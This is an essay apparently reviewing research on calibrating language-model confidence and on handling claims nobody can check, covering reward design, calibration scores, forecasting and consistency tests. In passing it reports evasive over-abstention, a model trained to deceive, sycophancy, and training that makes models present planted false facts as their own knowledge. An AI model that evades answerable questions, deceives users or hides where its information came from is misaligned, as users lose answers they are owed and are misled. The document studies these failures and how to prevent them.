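If the chance of being right is q, the average reward is 7q − 2 without the marker and 3.5q with it. The marker therefore raises the average reward when q is below about 0.57. Using it more than twice brings a further penalty, since otherwise an uncertain model could use it everywhere.

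Across six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38.0% to 58.7% with training. Accuracy also rose, from 17.7% to 28.5%, but this was because the model gave a final answer in the required form more often (99.9% of the time, up from 58.9%). Among replies in that form, accuracy was about 30% before training and 29% after.

The marker was more useful for deciding when to search. Guo and colleagues combined it with a probe that uses the model's activations at the marker to predict whether the answer will be wrong. Together they sent 88.2% of wrong answers to a search tool, up from 15.1% with the untrained model. But the marker doesn't show why the model is uncertain, so it would trigger a search for the number of stars, which a search can't find, as well as for the school's founding date, which it might.

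Liu and Wang go further and have the model split a long answer into separate claims, each with its own confidence. As well as teaching the model to give inconclusive claims about 0.5, they train it in three stages:

1. The model learns the format. A reward also discourages claims that are irrelevant, vague or impossible to verify on their wording.
2. It compares two versions of the same answer, which contain the same claims but different confidences, and learns to prefer the version whose confidences fit the evidence better.
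3. It earns 1 − 0.6 for each correct claim and −0.6 for each incorrect one. The confidence figures themselves receive no reward at this stage.

Deducting 0.6 points for each claim sets another threshold, because a claim then raises the expected reward only if its chance of being correct is above 60%. If the deduction were 1 point, a correct claim would add nothing and an incorrect one would subtract a point, so the model would do best to say as little as possible.

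With Llama 3.1 8B, the share of correct claims rose from 45.7% to 65.9% in biographies and from 74.5% to 90.2% on LongFact, a set of questions that call for long answers. The confidences didn't improve everywhere, and in biographies they were slightly worse than the original model's at separating correct claims from incorrect ones.

When Liu and Wang also rewarded correctness and calibration together, about 95% of the confidence figures ended up above 0.9. As the model made fewer errors, high confidence was right more often, and differences in the claims themselves outweighed the reward for calibration, so they do not adjust the confidence figures in the third stage.

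The method handles unverifiable claims mostly by training the model to omit them. If the third stage counts an inconclusive claim as incorrect, as VeriScore's published score does, the model also learns to omit true details that few people have written about. That may be sensible for a biography, but it won't help a user who asks directly about such a detail and needs to know whether anyone could confirm it.

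### Is it enough to label the training text?

Experiments with false documents suggest that labelling text in the training data as false or unverified is not a reliable substitute for special rewards.

*Believe It or Not* (2025) trained a model further on artificial documents that presented a false claim as fact, then tested how strongly the model believed it. In some versions, each document opened with a short warning that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. In others, a longer introduction identified the false parts. The warnings weakened the model's belief only in egregious claims, meaning those that contradict well-known facts. The model still came to treat more plausible claims as true.

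The model could understand the warnings. When the researchers asked it whether such a document was trustworthy, it easily identified the contents as false. During training, it either didn't use this ability or absorbed the claims anyway.

One likely reason is that this kind of training rewards a model for predicting the next word. The sentences after the warning are written as if the claim were true, so learning the claim as fact helps the model predict them, while the warning helps little. These documents were about false claims, but a label such as "nobody has confirmed this" would have the same weakness. Unverified claims are also rarely obviously false. For example, a made-up founding date for a village school contradicts nothing the model has learned.

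A model can learn to use a label if the label helps it predict the text. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, trained a model on documents about thousands of false facts, with the relevant fact in a labelled slot before each document. When they later put a new false fact in the slot, the model acted on it without mentioning its source in 86% of replies to simple questions, compared with 9% for the original model.

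Sutradhar and Roger wanted to make models believe false things for safety tests, so they wanted the model to present a supplied fact as its own knowledge. In a further stage, they rewarded it for acting on the fact and never naming the source, which made it name the source less often. This is the wrong direction for teaching models to tell claims apart. When the original model went along with a supplied fact, it almost always said where the fact came from. Training can remove that habit, and a reward for naming the source might strengthen it, though they didn't test this.

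### What companies ask of their models

AI companies also publish guidelines on how their models should behave. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, from January 2026, the model should be calibrated and open about its own confidence. It should avoid deliberate vagueness but may openly decline to answer. The constitution says Claude usually can't verify who it is talking to. Good evidence that a user is a doctor may justify a fuller answer about maximum drug doses, but Claude should remember that people sometimes pretend to be someone they aren't.

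OpenAI's first Model Spec, from May 2024, ranked the possible outcomes of a factual question from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Guo and colleagues' four rewards follow the same order but leave out the option of giving no answer. A ranking like this works for Riga or the village school, but it can't be used to rank replies about the number of stars, because it assumes that someone can tell whether the answer is right.

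### How to avoid rewarding evasion

A model rewarded for saying "this cannot be verified" may start saying it about anything difficult. The phrase sounds careful, and many graders would struggle to prove it wrong. UA-Bench found that even without such a reward, models did this with the question about Wikipedia's page on dragons.

The simplest protection is to penalise the phrase when it is false. Suppose a correct "nobody can check this" earns 1 point, a false one loses B points, and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model thinks there is a chance u that nobody can check the claim, using the phrase pays only when

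u > B/(1 + B).

If B is 0, using the phrase raises the model's expected score whenever there is any chance that it is true. With a penalty of 1, as in Ren and colleagues' method for "data uncertain", the model needs to be more than 50% sure. With a penalty of 9, it needs to be more than 90% sure. A high penalty seems right, because someone wrongly told that nobody knows will stop looking. The neutral score for "I don't know" is just as important, because it lets a model that merely lacks the answer say so without being penalized.

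The reward should also account for the answers a cautious model fails to give. A model that declines every question never falls short of an accuracy target, so He and colleagues also use a second score. At a threshold p, this score is 1 − p for a right answer, −p for a wrong one, and 0 for abstaining. On competition mathematics, raising the threshold removed wrong answers much faster than right ones, so their model was mostly declining questions it would have got wrong.

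They also trained the model with a threshold of 0 about 10% of the time, meaning it should answer every question. This makes evasion easier to detect, because a model that declines a question at a moderate threshold but nearly always gets it right at 0 was evading. With the threshold at 0, the larger model got 64.1% of all questions right, compared with 64.0% after ordinary training, so learning to abstain hadn't reduced its ability to answer.

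The choice of training questions matters too. Ren and colleagues kept 57% of their problems answerable and told the rewriting model to stay close to the original style when it removed a condition from a problem. If every unverifiable question shared a telltale feature, the model could learn to recognize that feature, as the NEI-CAP verifiers did with placeholders.

Rewarding the phrase only when the model also identifies what is missing would give stronger protection. "Nobody can check this" is hard to grade, but a historian can examine the claim that no record of Caesar's meals on that day survives. To call the question about dragons uncheckable, the model would have to say that Wikipedia keeps no record of old edits, which a grader could refute in a minute. None of the training methods described here includes this requirement.

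All these penalties depend on correctly labeled training questions, but the correct label can change if an archive opens or a new instrument makes a question answerable. Training on outdated labels would then reward a model for calling a claim unverifiable when people can now check it, so trainers need to date the labels and review them.

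## How can success be measured when some claims have no answer key?

A calibration score compares a model's confidence with what turned out to be true, so it can include only claims that somebody knows to be true or false. Suppose Model A and Model B give identical, well-calibrated answers to a thousand questions about geography. When someone asks whether the number of stars in the observable universe is even, A gives "even" a probability of 0.5 and B gives it 0.95. B's confidence has no basis, but the two calibration scores stay equal because nobody can check the answers about the stars.

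### What a calibration score leaves out

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, from September 2026, shows how much these scores depend on the answer key, since a model looks overconfident when the key marks its right answer wrong. The researchers asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 100 trivia questions. They dropped one, about the origin of French fries, because the answer is disputed. They also reread every answer that the key marked wrong and found that four of DeepSeek's and three of Sonnet's were right. For example, the key listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, but he won eight, as the model had answered.

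With the corrected key, the models' stated confidence was a good guide to which answers were right, with an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet. Checking whether three more attempts gave the same answer worked less well (0.765 and 0.790). All three extra attempts repeated the original error in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight.

The confidence figures also depended on how the request for them was worded. When the researchers rephrased the request, or asked for the chance of being wrong instead of right, the figures for the same answers changed by 0.04 to 0.08 on average. Between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8, which would change whether a system using that threshold looked them up.

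The researchers also had DeepSeek write 100 claims about 20 people, each with a confidence, and had Sonnet compare them with Wikipedia. Sonnet labelled 20 claims contradicted, but the researchers checked these by hand and relabelled 15 as "supported" or "insufficient evidence". The final count was 83 supported, 5 contradicted and 12 with insufficient evidence. DeepSeek's average confidence was 0.92 for the supported claims and 0.83 for the contradicted ones. The confidence results exclude the other 12 claims, so they would be the same whether DeepSeek had given those claims 0.5 or 0.99.

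### Waiting for the answer

Some claims have no answer key today but will have one later. A tester can record a model's probability for an election result now and score it after the vote. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) describes a live tournament in which 12 models forecast the answers to 31 yes-or-no questions. Their median forecasts were statistically indistinguishable from those of a crowd of 925 people.

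However, 31 questions are too few to show much. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of 31 independent events a probability of 0.7. The expected Brier score is 0.21, compared with 0.25 for always answering 0.5. Chance alone would typically move the forecaster's score by about 0.03, so a forecaster with real knowledge could easily score no better than one who always answers 0.5.

Testers can avoid the wait by asking about events that happened after a model's training cutoff. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, put 100 such questions to five open models and tried several ways of combining their answers, none of which did better than chance. This kind of test requires turning off web search and knowing the model's real cutoff.

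The outcome of a distant event may come too late to be useful. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) introduces 900 questions that will resolve by the end of 2028, when few people may still be using the models that answered them.

We may never learn whether the claims about Caesar and the stars are true. The closest substitute might be claims about sealed archives that will open on a known date, since these also concern past events that the model can't look up. Accurate forecasts of what the archives contain would be some evidence that a model handles missing records sensibly, but we would still be guessing that this carries over to records that no longer exist.

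### Checking answers against each other

A claim and its denial can't both be true, and one of them must be, so their probabilities should add up to 1. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, a forecaster gives 0.5 to Trump being elected president and 0.7 to someone else being elected. These add up to 1.2. Lowering each by 0.1 would improve the forecaster's total squared error whoever wins:

| Outcome | Error with 0.5 and 0.7 | Error with 0.4 and 0.6 |
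| --- | --- | --- |
| Trump wins | 0.25 + 0.49 = 0.74 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |
| Someone else wins | 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 |

The tester can therefore show before the election that the forecasts are faulty. The same check works for a model that gives a probability of 0.5 to "the number of stars is even" and 0.7 to "the number of stars is odd", even though nobody will ever count the stars.

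Other rules of probability provide more checks. Caesar can't be more likely to have sneezed on 1 March 60 BC than to have sneezed at some time that year. The probability that two things both happen should equal the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first.

Paleka and colleagues tested models from 2024 against ten such rules. In more than half of the cases, OpenAI's o1-mini broke the rule about denials at least as badly as a forecaster who gives a claim a probability of 0.5 and its denial 0.6. Models that followed the multiplication rule more closely also tended to have better Brier scores, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.71 on two sets of questions. For the rule about denials, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so passing that check is a poor indicator of accuracy.

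A model can also be consistent and wrong. One that gives 0.99 to "Riga is in Estonia" and 0.01 to its denial passes the negation check, because the two add up to 1. So does a model that answers 0.5 to everything. The second model fails the multiplication rule, because it gives 0.5 to two claims both being true when its other answers imply 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. But when researchers adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to satisfy some of the rules, neither its accuracy nor its results on the other rules reliably improved, so training on a few checks might only teach a model to pass them.

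Consistency checks can reveal some errors that two models share. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two models accept both claims, they share an error, and a tester can see this without knowing which claim is false. The check misses the error if both models accept only "61 is greater than 72", because their answers are consistent. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, the researchers found that the check exposed between 30% and 78% of shared errors, depending on the dataset and models.

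### Rewarding answers by what others say

Peer prediction scores an answer by how much it helps to predict other people's answers. Economists developed it for surveys in which nobody can check the responses. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted it for language models:

1. Several models answer the same question.
2. Another model, the "expert", estimates the probability that one of them would give the answer it gave.
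3. The expert sees a second model's answer and makes the estimate again.
4. The second model's score is the logarithm of the new probability minus the logarithm of the old one.

If a model's answer raises the expert's estimate from 0.5 to 0.8, the model scores ln(0.8 / 0.5), or 0.47. An evasive answer that leaves the estimate at 0.5 scores 0. If all the models start from the same beliefs about how answers are related, no model can raise its expected score by lying while the others are honest.

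In one experiment, the researchers used these scores to retrain an eight-billion-parameter model that had learned to deceive. The model recovered most of its lost truthfulness, although the expert model had only 0.135 billion parameters. They confirmed this on questions with known answers, so the result doesn't show that the method works without an answer key.

The method can fail when models have learned the same mistake. Suppose several models were trained on a web page that says a village school opened in 1920, when it really opened in 1850. Before seeing any answers, the expert gives a 5% chance that one model will say 1920. If the expert then sees another model answer 1920, the estimate rises to 60% and that answer scores 2.48. If the expert instead sees the correct answer, 1850, the estimate falls to 3% and that answer scores −0.51, which is worse than the 0 for an evasive reply.

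Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, tries to reward people who know something that the majority doesn't. Each person answers a question and predicts how many others will give each answer. The score for the answer is

ln(actual share of people who gave it / predicted share),

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. An answer therefore scores well if it is more common than people expected. There is also a score for the prediction, which is 0 if it is exactly right and negative otherwise.

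Denisov-Blanch and colleagues use the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (the capital is Harrisburg). Suppose eight out of ten people say yes and expect 95% of people to say yes. The other two say no, but expect 80% to say yes because they know the mistake is common. The table gives their scores, followed by those of ten invented models that share the mistake but have different expectations.

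| Respondents | Answer | Predicted share of "yes" | Score for answer | Score for prediction | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eight people | Yes | 95% | −0.14 | −0.14 | −0.28 |
| Two people | No | 80% | 1.11 | 0.00 | 1.11 |
| Eight models | Yes | 70% | 0.25 | −0.03 | 0.22 |
| Two models | No | 40% | −0.54 | −0.33 | −0.88 |

Both groups vote eight to two, but the correct answer wins only among the people. The two models that answer correctly underestimate how common the mistake is, so "yes" is more popular than the group predicted. If all ten models made the mistake, there would be no correct answer to reward.

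Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested a related rule, which picks whichever answer is more popular than predicted. It didn't consistently beat a single answer from one model. On 35 yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the rule was wrong 80% of the time. These questions are unusually hard for models because the exam's creators kept questions that leading models had failed. In another experiment, the researchers showed models random strings of characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. Some pairs of models agreed more often than chance would explain, even though there was no right answer. So if models agree that the number of stars is even, their agreement may not be evidence that it is.

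Shared errors are common on real questions too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong, so better models may not solve the problem.

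Agreement among one model's attempts has the same weakness. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) looked at hard science questions on which at least 80% of GPT-4.1's attempts agreed, and found that the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

Prelec's method may be better suited to testing whether a model reports what it believes. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) used it as a training reward in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, replacing the crowd with many replies from the same model. After training, the model changed its answer under pressure from a user 4% of the time, down from 23%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. But the reward favours the answer the model already believes, so it can't correct a false belief.

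### Changing the evidence

Another test keeps the claim the same and changes the information the model has about it. For example, the claim might be that a village school opened in 1920.

| What the tester tells the model | Reasonable confidence | Can anyone check it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The county archive has the school's register | 0.30 | Yes, at the archive |
| The register gives 1920 | 0.98 | Yes, at the archive |
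| The register gives another year | 0.02 | Yes, at the archive |
| The register survives, and an elderly neighbour remembers 1920 | 0.60 | Yes, at the archive |
| A fire destroyed the register and every other record of the date | 0.30 | Nobody, with any known record |
| The register survives, and the village church has a new roof | 0.30 | Yes, at the archive |

None of this news changes when the school opened, so only the model's confidence and its verdict on whether the claim can be checked should change. The fire should change the verdict but not the confidence, and the neighbour's memory should change the confidence but not the verdict. A model that starts calling the claim false after the fire has confused a lack of evidence with evidence against the claim. The news about the roof should change neither, so it helps identify models that react to any new text.

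One of Paleka and colleagues' rules adds a numerical check. The confidence before anyone opens the register should equal the average of the possible confidences afterwards, weighted by how likely each result is. If q is the model's probability that the register gives 1920, then

0.30 = 0.98q + 0.02(1 − q),

so q should be about 0.29. A model that gives q as 0.60 has contradicted itself, and the tester can point this out without visiting the archive.

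The test needs claims the model hasn't already learned. A tester also has to decide how much each piece of news should matter. Most people would agree about the fire and the roof, but 0.60 for the neighbour's memory is debatable. It would be safer to require only that the confidence rise.

### Five leading models and no "unverifiable" option

*Beyond Benchmarks*, a 2026 study by the fact-checking platform Lenz, compares models' verdicts with each other instead of with an answer key. Five models with web search, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, judged 1,000 recent claims from the platform's users. They had to choose "true", "mostly true", "mixed", "mostly false" or "false", and rate their confidence from 1 to 10.

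All five models gave usable verdicts on 997 claims. Their verdicts differed on 63% of these, though many of the differences were small, such as "true" against "mostly true". On 23% of the claims, at least two verdicts were two or more steps apart, and on 3% one verdict was "true" and another was "false". The models gave a confidence of 9 or 10 for 76% of their answers. When all five gave a confidence of 9 or 10 on a claim, their verdicts were two or more steps apart only 3% of the time, compared with 54% when at least one model gave a confidence of 6 or lower.

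The scale has no option for unverifiable claims. "Mixed" means that a claim has both accurate and inaccurate parts, which doesn't describe the claim that the number of stars is even. If five models all identified that claim as unverifiable, they would still have to choose a verdict from the scale. They might choose different verdicts and count as disagreeing, or all choose "false" and count as unanimous. The missing option could therefore make the disagreement rate too high or too low.

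Lenz left out the option to abstain because models differ in how willing they are to use it, and because abstaining leaves the user without a result. It argues that models can express doubt through the confidence figure instead. But a low figure doesn't show whether only this model lacks the answer or nobody has it.

One model may have used the confidence scale to abstain. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 24 answers a confidence of 1, which means "completely uncertain", and all its others at least 8. No other model ever gave a 1 or a 2. Gemini labeled 18 of those 24 claims "true" and 6 "false", and the study counts these verdicts like any others. Someone could check whether Gemini's reasons for them describe the claims as unverifiable.

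Probably few claims are affected, because Lenz rewrites users' claims to make them reasonably verifiable. Rewriting removes vague wording but can't supply missing records. Repeating the study with an "unverifiable" option and a request to name the missing evidence would show how many of the disagreements came from forced guesses.

### An illustration: one test with three scores

A single test can combine these methods, as in this example with invented results. A tester collects 300 claims, sorts them by truth and checkability, and has Model A and Model B label each one "true", "false" or "unverifiable". For the claims that nobody can check, the tester counts only "unverifiable" as correct.

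| Claims | Number | Example | A's correct labels | B's correct labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True, checkable | 100 | Riga is in Latvia | 95 | 73 |
| False, checkable | 100 | Riga is in Estonia | 95 | 72 |
| Almost certainly true, uncheckable | 50 | Caesar sneezed in 60 BC | 20 | 48 |
| Open, uncheckable | 50 | The number of stars is even | 30 | 47 |
| All | 300 | | 240 | 240 |

Both models have an overall accuracy of 80%. A single label can't show that the claim about Caesar is both almost certainly true and uncheckable, so the tester asks separately whether each claim is more likely true or false, how probable it is, and whether anyone can check it, and with what.

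| Score | Measure | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truth | Correct best guesses on checkable claims | 95% | 95% |
| Confidence | Brier score on checkable claims (lower is better) | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Confidence | Average total for an open claim and its denial (should be 1) | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Confidence | Average probability for claims like Caesar's sneeze | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Checkability | Checkable claims recognised | 100% | 75% |
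| Checkability | Uncheckable claims recognised | 50% | 95% |

Model A guesses when nobody could know. It recognises only half of the uncheckable claims, and its probabilities for "even" and "odd" add up to far more than 1. Model B is evasive, calling a quarter of the checkable claims unverifiable although its best guesses are as good as A's. It also gives 0.5 to every claim it labels unverifiable, including the one about Caesar's sneeze. Checking that the probabilities of a claim and its denial add up to 1 doesn't catch this, because 0.5 and 0.5 do. The tester has to work out from ordinary facts about sneezing that the probability of the sneeze claim should be close to 1.

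Model A needs training to recognise uncheckable claims, while model B needs a penalty for calling checkable claims unverifiable. Averaging the three scores would hide this difference again.

The checkability score still needs an answer key, even though it doesn't require anyone to know whether the claims are true. The tester has to specify who could check each claim, with what resources, and when, and have several people independently label its checkability. When they disagree, the tester could record the split instead of forcing a single label.
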